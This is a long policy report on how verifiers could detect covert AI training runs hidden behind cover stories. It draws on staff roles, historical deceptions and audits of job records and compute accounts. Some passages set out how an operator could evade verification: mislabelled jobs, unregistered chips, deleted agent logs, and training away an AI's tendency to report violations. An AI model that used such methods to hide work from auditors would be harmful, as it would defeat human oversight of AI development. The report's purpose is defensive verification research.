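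Faults that could lie in either the hardware or the training code are the most revealing. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the causes of three kinds of failure during one month of jobs on more than 2,000 chips. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 21 came from the infrastructure and 41 from the users' code. Of 26 jobs that hung, the infrastructure caused 21 and code caused five. In four other cases, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, became a meaningless value, and the infrastructure caused three of these. Neither reliability staff nor training engineers could have diagnosed all of these failures alone. A cover story that keeps the two groups apart would therefore become hard to maintain within weeks.

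Sometimes a chip returns wrong answers without reporting an error. Meta blamed this silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). The first sign may be a jump in the loss, and anyone given a full description of that symptom learns that a model is being trained. An operator could withhold the description and ask only for hardware tests, but finding the fault would then take longer. Even knowing the symptoms, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines in one case of silent corruption.

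The best-documented example of staff having to pool what they knew comes from Lablup. Starting a training run on 60 servers should have taken minutes but took more than eight hours, and the problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. The cluster involved five organisations: a cloud operator, the model's developer, Lablup, the chip maker and the storage supplier. Each server's storage traffic looked ordinary. The organisations had to put their measurements on one timeline to find that the training software's large, orderly reads were reaching the storage system as many small, scattered ones. After they fixed this, starting up took less than eight minutes. The storage supplier had to learn how the training software read its data, which a covert project would have to hide from a deceived supplier. But this project was open, and a state with its own storage experts might solve such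 a problem using only people who knew the cluster's real purpose.

Storage staff may notice covert training even without a crisis. On Lablup's cluster, the chips paused about every two hours and 13 minutes while each server wrote about 20 gigabytes of saved training state, or 1.2 terabytes in all. Between saves, storage traffic almost stopped. The interval lengthened to 3.3 hours and then shortened to 1.4 as the developers moved to longer texts, so an engineer could have followed the stages of training on a graph of disk writes. The stored data grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days. Routine backups could explain regular writes for a while, but probably not writes that always coincide with a pause in the chips' work.

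On the network, training shows up as many servers acting together. Inference can also cause traffic between servers, because a single copy of a large model may be spread across several of them. But that traffic should rise and fall with users' requests, and one group of servers should be able to stop while the others carry on. Wan and colleagues note that MegaScale, a system for managing large training runs, treats a sudden drop in network traffic as an alarm. A network engineer who sees the same drop across thousands of servers would have good reason to keep a record of it.

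Scheduler administrators can see a suspicious reservation before anything breaks. A synchronised run needs all its chips at once, because a partial allocation would sit idle waiting for the rest, whereas an inference service can add and remove servers a few at a time as demand changes. Administrators might accept that 30,000 chips are a reserve for a large customer, but that explanation weakens if the chips run at full load for weeks and nobody can name the customer. Even when encryption hides the work itself, administrators can still see the reservation's size, start date and approver.

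Baker and colleagues do not list finance staff as witnesses at a known site. That seems right for purchasing staff, since the chips are genuine and in the declared building. Accountants who divide costs among products are better placed to notice covert training. A 10^26 FLOP run would take 70 million GPU-hours, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative $2 each. Some of that could be passed off as idle capacity, because chips are often underused. Lablup cites an analysis of Microsoft clusters in which median chip use was about 52%. The remaining cost would be harder to explain if someone tried to work out the cost of serving each customer and could not assign it to any of them.

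Kernel engineers write the small programs, called kernels, that run on the chips. Inference needs fast kernels too, so most of their work looks innocent. But a service that only runs finished models doesn't need kernels that compute gradients or update weights, so a request for one would look suspicious.

Evaluators see the trained model but not the training run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes testing models for capability gains that no permitted activity can explain. He argues that such a gain would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how training affects capabilities, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An evaluator can also be told that the model came from another company, though that claim is easy to check.

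Scher suggests that organisations submit regular statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no prohibited research is under way. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A cover story weakens it further, since a salesperson, a technician and a purchasing manager could all believe the story and sign in good faith. The verifier, rather than the organisation, should choose the signatories from the bottom half of the table.

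### Staff whose task is the training

Someone has to watch the training loss and decide how to respond. Engineers stopped one 1,000-chip job so often to repair faults or change the training method that Wan and colleagues recorded 28 separate runs in ten days. Across all training jobs at ByteDance over three months, they counted 9,582 deliberate restarts to change code or data, about 17% of all incidents. An engineer making those changes would have to know that the model's weights were being updated.

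The same is true of researchers who choose the final design and data, but not of everyone who contributes an idea. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to create about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A researcher could test an idea on one server, hear that it will make inference cheaper, and never learn that a secret run used it. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so somebody has to test them on more chips, and that person is much harder to mislead. People who write reinforcement learning tasks and scoring programs might likewise think they are preparing tests for a finished model.

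At least one executive must also know, because taking 30,000 chips from a commercial service requires authority over its managers. The people who know about the run won't necessarily be loyal. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be useful partly because people working on a secret run may themselves fear the danger it creates.

### How the cover story changes the sorting

At a cloud company that rents out chips for AI training, everyone expects synchronised traffic and run-wide failures, so network, storage and reliability staff might never notice the deception. The useful witnesses are the salesperson who signed the contract, the accountant who receives the payments, and the support engineer who answers the customer's questions, because they know the customer. A customer that rents 30,000 chips and never disputes a bill or asks for help deserves a closer look.

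A frontier training run would need most of a scientific supercomputer's chips, so the scientists who normally use it would notice longer queues. The staff who award computing time would have to approve a very large project or be told why they could not. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a claimed activity makes sense for the organisation, and give the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A similar claim would be more believable from a national laboratory, but meteorologists elsewhere would expect to see the forecasts.

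### When some training is allowed

The table assumes that the site has no legitimate reason to train models, but an agreement may allow some training. The MIRI draft would let an operator carry out runs of up to 10^24 FLOP with approval. A run of that size would take a thousand H100s 29 days at 40% utilisation. During that month, the site's staff would see gradients, saved training states, run-wide failures and a falling loss, all from lawful training.

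Network, storage, kernel and reliability staff could then remain deceived throughout a prohibited run, because nothing in their daily work would look unusual. Even a training engineer, who knows that training is happening, might believe the verifier had approved it.

A lawful programme cannot explain the size of the run. A training engineer who knows the number of weights and tokens can estimate the total FLOP with the usual rule of thumb. For 30 billion weights and 5 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^23, just inside the limit. For the trillion-weight model in the running example, it is about a hundred times the limit. Administrators can make a rougher estimate from the number of chips and the days they were in use. Asking staff at such a site whether they have seen any training is therefore of little use, and the verifier needs to ask how large the run was and how long it lasted.

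Staff also need something to compare their answers with, so Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. A person may know facts that contradict the declaration without knowing of any violation. For example, an engineer who has spent three months on a model would notice that the operator had declared it as a one-month project. If the operator splits the work so that only those at the top know the totals, each person's answers will look lawful, and the verifier has to add them up.

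### Secrecy inside AI companies

Security rules at an AI company may legitimately keep employees from knowing what the next team is doing. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, partly out of fear that Chinese rivals were copying its work. SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying the report, describes stricter staff vetting and a system called tenting, which limits who can learn about a project. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reports that only colleagues with clearance could discuss the o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, with the team developing it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another.

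All three accounts rest on the same newspaper report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. They still show that a leading developer can build an important model while forbidding many of its employees to ask about it. Secrecy at an AI company is therefore very weak evidence of cheating for a verifier. It also makes a cover story easier to maintain, because deceived workers who are used to being refused information are less likely to find another refusal suspicious.

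The comparison with covert training is limited because OpenAI's staff knew that their employer trained AI models, so the rules hid only the details of a project. The operator of a declared inference service would also have to hide the nature of the business.

Secrecy also frustrates teams and slows collaboration, according to City AM. In a large run, staff who aren't allowed to share their measurements would take longer to find the cause of a storage fault like Lablup's. An operator can keep its teams apart and accept longer stoppages, or tell more people about the run and risk a leak.

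Scher suggests using similar restrictions for the opposite purpose. Researchers at high-risk organisations might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices, so that they cannot carry out prohibited research unseen. Whether such rooms help the verifier depends on who controls them. If only the operator holds the access records, the rooms also keep deceived workers from comparing what they know.

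### Fewer witnesses as AI agents take over the work

Automated systems and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) now do much of the work that would expose a deceived engineer to a training run. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where, by July 2025, software could detect and repair most disruptions without human help. ByteDance's system removes whole groups of suspect machines instead of finding the exact cause of each fault, so reliability staff can receive servers to test with little explanation of what went wrong.

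Agents can also handle faults that once required several people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. One employee observed that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and now ask Claude. When colleagues make fewer of these requests to each other, they have fewer chances to hear about a strange project.

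OpenAI reports a similar change. Its agents now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and employees use human-run support channels less, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day in October. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

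The roles in the middle of the table are at greatest risk of disappearing. Agents are replacing the administrators, kernel engineers and reliability staff who might believe the cover story until a run-wide failure, and an agent could fix that failure overnight without any deceived worker needing to hear about it. Someone still has to replace failed chips by hand, but that person may never discover the truth. People also still have to decide what to train. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

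It is uncertain how far this has gone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a November survey, describes one effort to connect agents to detailed fault records from training clusters as still in progress. Published systems probably lag behind what the leading companies use internally. A state without access to the best models would need more people.

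Agents leave records, however, often fuller than a person's. To repair a training job, an agent has to read the job's settings and error messages, and its log can preserve both along with every command it ran. OpenAI said it monitors for risky actions whenever its Astra model is used as an agent, including in training and evaluation, in a statement quoted in a news article that US Congress member Ted Lieu's office republished. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring employees closely.

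This evidence is weaker because the operator usually holds it. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may have its own copy of the conversation. If the operator runs its own model, it can delete or rewrite the logs undetected unless someone outside has a copy or a digital fingerprint of them. Scher mentions a signed ledger of an organisation's software code, kept for later audit. A similar ledger for agents' logs would make deletions visible, provided it was in place before the run began.

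An AI agent might also act as a witness. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate agreements. They thought this would probably be feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Baker and colleagues go further, raising the possibility of requiring automated engineers to report violations. An operator could train that behaviour away, but the people who did the training would then know that the operator had something to hide.

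## What earlier cover stories show about who can be deceived

No AI treaty is in force yet, so there are no violations to study. A verifier who wants to check which staff could believe a cover story throughout, which only until some event, and which never has to look at older secrets, five of which are well documented. Total headcounts are a poor guide to who could be deceived in these cases, because one person who reads a specification may learn more than thousands who read dials.

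| Case | What people were told | Who could believe it | Who could not | What first failed to fit | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge uranium plant, 1944–45 | Only that the work was vital to the war | Machine operators | Senior scientists | Samples that a chemist recognised as atomic | Nobody |
| Glomar Explorer, early 1970s | A ship for mining the seabed | The hull designer, Soviet observers | The team that chose the lifting claw | Nothing about the ship itself | Journalists, after leaks |
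| Biopreparat, from 1973 | Civil medicines and vaccines | Outsiders, perhaps some staff working on cures | Weapons scientists, senior managers | Testimony from insiders | Defectors, then foreign governments |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | An independent maker of secure cipher machines | Salespeople, customers, most of the board | Chief executives, the scientific adviser | Weak ciphers that engineers could not fix | A former head of research, then a salesman |
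| Room 641A, from 2003 | Nothing about the room | AT&T's customers | Whoever ran the equipment inside | A cabinet that the circuits did not need | A retired technician |

### Operators and builders

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, about 10,000 young women ran its calutrons, the machines that separated the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. The rules they followed used letters to stand for quantities. For example, according to Amusing Planet's *The Calutron Girls Who Helped Built The Atomic Bomb* (2022), an operator would get the Q and R she wanted if the M and G voltages were up. If the needle drifted too far, she called someone else.

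The operators did the job just as well without knowing its purpose. The Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018) reports that they outperformed a group of scientists in a contest. One operator, Ruth Huddleston, found out what she had been making the day after the bombing, according to an article that Brewminate republished from the US National Archives. Her managers had hardly needed a cover story, since they gave the operators no purpose for the work.

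A chemist at Oak Ridge who analysed material from one of the reactors understood more than the operators did. The Marginalian (2013) reports that she knew the work was atomic but did not have enough information to understand the whole project. In a data centre, the technician who replaces chips by ticket is in the operators' position, and the evaluator who tests the finished model is in the chemist's.

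Skilled engineers can also stay deceived if the false purpose calls for the same design as the true one. In the late 1960s, the CIA wanted to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, and its engineers and contractors settled on a ship with a giant mechanical claw. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian* recounts that the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a deep-sea mining vessel, the Glomar Explorer. *Submerged* (Milgrom, 2020) reports that Chuck Cannon, a naval architect who worked on the hull, was told that the ship would mine manganese. The ship had a large opening in its bottom for bringing up the submarine, but a mining ship might need one too.

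The choice of deep-ocean mining helped the deception because few people could have said what a normal mining ship looked like. A 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, quoted by Gizmodo, called the industry particularly suitable as cover because it was in its infancy. The naval historian Norman Polmar told the Star-Advertiser that Soviet observers watched the lift without knowing what was happening, and that the cover story encouraged other people to look into seabed mining. Press leaks exposed the operation, including a *New York Times* article by Seymour Hersh on 19 March 1975. Aid's *Project Azorian* presents that article alongside the CIA's own declassified history.

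A cover story about running an inference service is easier to check, because many companies run one and a verifier can find out what a normal one contains. An operator who declares a purpose that nobody has built a large cluster for is harder to contradict, so the verifier should ask for more evidence.

### Engineers who could read the specification

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company and had weak ciphers built into the machines so they could read customers' messages. The fullest account in English is the Washington Post's investigation, which draws on classified histories from both agencies and was reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

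At first, only one board member knew about the CIA. The salespeople and most of the workforce had no reason to doubt the machines. The engineers who designed the ciphers did, because management kept replacing their strong designs with weaker ones. Two of the researchers, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, worked out that they could break one model by comparing 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. Officials at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, had objected when the company hired Caflisch in 1978 because she was "too bright to remain unwitting." She later designed a cipher so strong that executives stopped its production, but by then 50 machines containing it had been made.

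The executives led staff to believe that the outside designs came from Siemens, the German industrial firm that advised Crypto AG. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* adds that Siemens was prepared to pose as the company's owner if anyone asked. When the engineers' objections became too hard to answer, the chief executive told a few of them that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted." They took this to mean that the German government had imposed restrictions, and the explanation seems to have quietened them.

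A data-centre operator could make a similar admission. If its inference story were failing, it could confess to a smaller secret, such as a confidential government customer, and staff who had sensed that something was hidden would feel that they had found it. Anyone questioning the operator therefore needs to check the confession too.

Keeping experts deceived was hard on the people who had to do it. According to Crypto Museum, the agencies first installed a head of research who knew about the deception, but he could not fend off suspicious employees and angry customers, began drinking heavily and lost the job. His replacement also struggled in the role. The agencies did better with Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whose reputation discouraged colleagues from arguing. A covert training project that relied on deceived engineers would need somebody similar, so a respected technical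 figure who often overrules engineers without giving reasons is worth a verifier's attention.

Mark Klein was a technician who maintained AT&T's internet circuits in a building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying* reports that managers e-mailed technicians in 2002 to expect a visit from the NSA, and that in January 2003 Klein saw a secret room, Room 641A, under construction. Cables from the circuits he maintained ran through a cabinet that split the light signal and sent one copy to the room. In a statement published in CorpWatch's *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, Klein pointed out that the circuits did not need the cabinet, which weakened their signal. He concluded that its only purpose was to let a third party examine the traffic.

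Klein already knew that the NSA was involved, and without the e-mails he might have taken the splitter for test equipment. But he and the Crypto AG engineers both noticed a component that made the product worse at its stated job. Cannon's hull had no such component, as far as the published accounts show. Skill therefore seems to help only when the true purpose requires something that hinders the stated one. In a supposed inference service, regular pauses to save training state would be an example, because they delay users for no benefit.

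### From suspicion to a report

People who noticed a contradiction rarely reported it right away. Spoerndli stayed at Crypto AG for 16 years and Caflisch for about 17, and neither went to the authorities, as far as these accounts record. Spoerndli said he told himself it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were saying. Caflisch thought the choice was to leave or accept it. Staff at a national AI project could easily reason as Spoerndli did.

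Those who did speak had usually left their jobs. Klein had retired by the time he reported, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026). Cohn writes in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that Klein came to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, on 20 January 2006, three years after he saw the room being built. In that time, the secret cluster in the running example could have completed 11 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

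Crypto AG's former head of research and development went to the Swiss federal police in 1977, the year the company dismissed him. The police asked the army's signals office for help, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. In 1979 the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but it took until 1982 to get one. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, although the circuits did not match the user documentation.

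It is also unclear whether Peter Frutiger, the former research head, was ever deceived. The CIA's history treats him as an employee who worked out the secret. In a 2020 interview summarised by Crypto Museum, he claimed that he had known all along, had cooperated, and had left by choice for reasons of conscience. Minutes of a 1975 meeting he attended with CIA and NSA staff give his version some support. If he was right, he was a knowing participant with second thoughts when he went to the police, and the engineers who remained deceived reported nothing.

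The next warning came from Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months, though he knew nothing about the rigged machines. He came home suspicious, and the media took up his case after the company dismissed him in 1993. Crypto Museum recounts that he telephoned Frutiger a week after losing his job. The CIA and BND had wanted the company to keep both men close, with good reason, because the two could combine Bühler's grievance from his travels with Frutiger's knowledge of the ciphers.

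The police reopened the matter in 1994 and questioned 21 people, including Bühler and members of the board. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the others had heard rumours. The police never established who owned the company. Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since late 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of this. A verifier could therefore learn little from 19 of 21 interviews even when there is a real deception. A government's assurance about a company on its territory may also be false, even if its police are investigating in good faith.

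Klein's report was stronger because he brought documents. In a brief published by EFF, his lawyers argued that the Justice Department had reviewed the documents and chosen not to classify them, and that AT&T had never told him to treat what he knew as classified. Deceived workers may often lack such instructions, since an operator cannot easily explain which records are sensitive without hinting at why. The index to EFF's *Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2019), from a lawsuit against the NSA, lists Klein's sworn declaration of July 2012. It also shows that the trial court ruled for the government in 2019, despite Klein's documented report.

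Biopreparat shows that an inspection may reveal little when lawful and prohibited work share a site. The Soviet Union set it up in 1973, a year after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, it was a civilian pharmaceutical organisation with about 40 facilities, where roughly half the staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, confirms the scale in his memoir, *Biohazard*. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

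By 1990 the cover story was losing credibility inside the government. A presentation by CISSM (2013), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, recounts that when Alibek delivered the official reply to American and British accusations, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, said he knew none of it was true. American and British inspectors who toured four facilities in 1991 found cleaned laboratories and met with denials, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, which cites an article in *The New Yorker*. Alibek later defected to the United States, and outsiders learned about the programme largely from former scientists and administrators like him. An AI developer with a licence for some training would also have genuine work to show visitors.

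### How far the comparison holds

These cases cannot give a detection rate, because the record leaves out secrets that were never discovered, and there may be many of them. The Daily Herald reports that, besides Crypto AG, the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and propped up a third, and that the classified histories give no details of either. An estimate based on Crypto AG alone would leave out both companies, whose staff may never have noticed anything.

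The choice of witnesses adds to the bias. Journalists look for employees who had doubts, and people remember their doubts more clearly once they know the truth. The CIA's history has the opposite slant, since its writers were describing their own side's success. The Swiss committee accepted the history as authentic but found that some of its details about Switzerland were wrong. So the claim that skilled engineers tend to notice a senseless specification rests on a handful of people, most of them at one company. That is enough evidence for deciding whom to question first, but a verifier should not treat the engineers' silence as proof that a site has no covert training.

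Wartime secrecy also differs from commercial secrecy. Oak Ridge's operators accepted that nobody would tell them what they were doing, in a closed community where, according to The Marginalian, no one talked about work. Employees of a cloud company can resign and join a competitor. Crypto AG is the better comparison for such a company. It kept its staff content with good pay and perks, including the use of a sailboat. A government that presented AI as a race for national survival might still get something closer to wartime discipline.

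The largest difference is that the secret product of covert training, a file of weights, could stay inside the building. Crypto AG had to hand its machines to customers, and according to Crypto Museum, Italy and Egypt had found flaws in them by 1976 and the Argentine navy did in 1979. Customers of an inference service used as cover would receive genuine answers, and outsiders would have nothing to test until the operator used the secretly trained model. However, a data centre produces far more records than a 1940s factory, so a suspicious employee has more to report than an Oak Ridge operator, who could have described only a few dials.

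## Auditing job records and compute accounts

The scheduler keeps the most useful of a data centre's records, because ordinary work cannot start on the cluster's chips without passing through it. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and many other machines use a free scheduler called Slurm. The manual for Slurm's *sacct*, the command that prints job records, lists more than a hundred fields. These matter most to an auditor:

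| Field | Where the value comes from | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| User and project account | The login that submitted the job | Whom to question, unless several people share the login |
| Job name | Free text from the submitter | Nothing reliable |
| Comment and grouping key | Free text; staff can edit the comment later | Nothing reliable |
| Chips and servers | The scheduler | The job's size and which hall it ran in |
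| Start and end times | The scheduler | Its length, and therefore its GPU-hours |
| Exit state | The scheduler | Whether it finished, ran out of time or died with a failed server |
| Command and working directory | The submitter | The names of the program and its folder, which the submitter may have chosen |
| Job script | The submitter; Slurm keeps it only if the site has switched this on | What the job was supposed to do, step by step |

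Labels such as "inference" and "climate model" usually go in the job name, and Slurm does not check that the name matches the work. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for identifying programs on LUMI, calls these names unreliable because users can type anything. Many programs keep the compiler's default name, a.out, and a Python program may show up only as "python". A label is therefore evidence only of what somebody typed, but it still has some value because it commits the operator to a claim that other records can contradict.

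An auditor who relies on Slurm's default settings can also miss jobs and restarts. With those settings, the `sacct` command lists only jobs since midnight on the cluster where the auditor runs it. If Slurm has restarted a job automatically, the list shows only the latest attempt. The 97-day run in the running example would stop about 14 times a day, and an auditor would see those restarts only by requesting duplicate records. An employee may see even less, because a site can let users view only their own jobs.

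### How records can mislead

Each way of misleading an auditor leaves a discrepancy somewhere else.

| Problem with the records | What the auditor sees | The check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | A large job with an ordinary name | Compare the name with the job's size, program and network traffic |
| Shared accounts | Many people's work under one login | Find out from access logs who submitted the largest jobs |
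| Reserved partitions | A block of chips in use, with few jobs listed | Compare the reservation with the jobs and power use on those servers |
| Missing records | A total that looks complete | Compare it with a physical count of the chips |
| False idle or repair time | Chips listed as spare or broken | Visit them unannounced and read the repair tickets |
| Split runs | Many jobs, each below a limit | Add up the jobs by customer, project and model |

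According to the manual for Slurm's *sreport*, the command that summarises a cluster's use, reserved chips generally count as allocated even when no job is running on them. Slurm divides the unused time equally among the accounts with access to the reservation. A summary could therefore show a reserved block as ordinary use by several departments, and an auditor could tell only from the list of individual jobs that none of those departments had run anything there.

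### The accounting identity

Compute accounting rests on one equation:

recorded GPU-hours + idle time + failed time = number of chips × hours in the period.

In the running example, 100,000 chips supply 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and the secret training uses 21.6 million of them. If the operator leaves the secret jobs out of the job records, everything else can total at most 50.4 million GPU-hours.

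The verifier has to count the chips independently, because the scheduler's own report balances automatically. The scheduler Slurm defines idle time as whatever is left after the other categories, and its report covers servers only while they are registered with it. If the operator never registered the 30,000 secret chips, the report would show a cluster of 70,000 chips with nothing missing.

An operator that expects an independent count has to enter the 21.6 million GPU-hours somewhere in its records. It cannot plausibly attribute them to failures. At the highest failure rate cited earlier, 625 of the site's servers break each month, and each would have to stay out of service for 180 days to account for the hours. Idle time is a little easier to inflate. An illustrative disclosure by Dean and Larsen puts it at 7%, and adding the secret share would raise that to 37%. But idle chips draw much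 less power than busy ones, and salespeople who are refusing orders would question why over a third of the cluster is idle.

An operator could best hide a covert training run by recording it as a job under a false label. GPU-hours measure how long chips are allocated, so a chip assigned to "customer inference" counts in full however few customers it serves. The compute accounts would then balance, and the verifier would need other evidence that the recorded work took place.

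### Comparing the records with other records

Bills are a good place to start because the customer also has a copy. At the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, a cloud company that claims to have rented out 21.6 million GPU-hours in a month should have received about $43 million for them. The auditor should confirm the payments with the bank and the customer, since an operator can fabricate invoices. The comparison is rougher for an inference service because it sells tokens instead of GPU-hours.

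Auditors can check a job's label against storage records. An inference server mostly reads the model's weights, whereas a training run repeatedly saves its state, which is about 14 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. Slurm can record how much each job writes to disk, so repeated writes of that size by a job labeled "inference" would need an explanation. Auditors can also check software logs for which version of the code a job loaded and who had changed it.

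Readings from the chips themselves are less independent than they look. Slurm can store how busy each chip was and how much memory it used, but its summary report shows zero for both even when the detailed records contain real values, so the auditor needs the detailed records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current chips provide few readings an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or imitate a chip. It proposes timing chips on set calculations to estimate how busy they are. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead measures the chip's electricity supply from outside the chip.

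### Identifying programs by their executables

On a scientific cluster, an auditor can examine the program file instead of its name. An ordinary hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if one byte of the file changes. A fuzzy hash changes only a little when the file changes a little, so comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. The auditor can use this score to recognise a new version of a known program, or a renamed copy.

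Jakobsche and colleagues tested program fingerprinting on LUMI between December 2024 and March 2025 with 12 volunteers, who ran 13,448 jobs. One program with an uninformative name and location perfectly matched a copy of a program called icon on all six fingerprint measures, including its function names and software libraries. Some of those libraries are specific to climate and weather research. An auditor could use the same method to confirm that a job labelled "climate model" is one.

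Detecting a program that does not belong is harder. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, trained a classifier on program files from the University of Basel's cluster. The full collection had 5,333 files from 92 kinds of software, and overall accuracy was about 89%. Of 852 test files from software the classifier had never seen, it correctly labelled 75% as unknown and mistook the rest for familiar programs. Some of those mistakes were harmless, such as matching a program to a copy of itself filed under a different spelling. The collection contained no malicious software, so the result does not show how well the method would work against someone trying to disguise a program.

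AI training is hard for these tools to identify. It usually runs through Python, so the program file is just the Python interpreter. The LUMI tool partly solves this by listing the packages that Python has loaded, but the same AI packages are often used for both training and inference. It also collects nothing from inside containers, the sealed software bundles in which many AI jobs run. The Basel classifier relies mainly on function names, which developers often remove to save space.

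Executable identification is therefore most useful when the declared purpose is conventional science. If a supposed climate simulation loads an AI package and no climate library, the mismatch is worth investigating, though it may be innocent because scientists now train AI weather models on the same machines. Both papers mention secret cryptocurrency mining as a reason to build such tools, and there is no similar innocent explanation for mining software.

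### Runs split among cloud providers

A customer might also hide a run from an honest cloud company by dividing it among several accounts or providers, so that no single job exceeds a reporting limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (AAAI, 2026), Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting a bank transaction to avoid a report, and propose a two-stage test to detect it.

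The first stage compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. It classifies a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as potential training. The threshold for total operations is deliberately set below the reporting limit, for example at 10^24 when the limit is 10^26, because small jobs may be parts of a larger run.

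The second stage adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. Inspectors would investigate if the total exceeded the reporting limit, or if the combined speed was high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

This depends on cooperation between companies. The paper assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers know who their customers are and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist say the reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political.

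They support their conclusion with analysis but do not test the method on real cloud records. Their best argument is that a customer can disguise a run by adding fake activity but cannot remove the computing the run needs. This seems right for total operations, because splitting a run into more jobs does not reduce the GPU-hours it needs.

The argument is weaker for bandwidth, which newer training methods reduce. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their test would fail if separate sites could train almost independently. They considered this unproven at large scale, citing experiments with four eight-chip servers. Covenant-72B, a 73-billion-weight model trained over the internet, has since made that view less convincing. Seferis and Fist also note that even infrequent exchanges would happen at regular intervals, which a provider could recognise.

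Honest customers would set off the test constantly. The test assumes that chips run at peak speed, so an inference service on 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies work at this scale, so inspectors could look into each one. The larger problem for a verifier is that the test relies on measurements controlled by the cloud company, which may itself be hiding the run.

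### Verified compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use all their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. The audits would be meant to confirm declared uses and rule out undeclared ones, much the same two goals as in Baker and colleagues' framework. The proposal is meant to slow AI development at companies that train models openly, but the records would also help a verifier test a cover story.

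In the database that Dean and Larsen propose, the details of each entry depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Person or account | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and data; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Access key or login | Model, number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training; the conversation, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it |
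| Inference inside the company | Access key | The same details, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens and the work it monitors |

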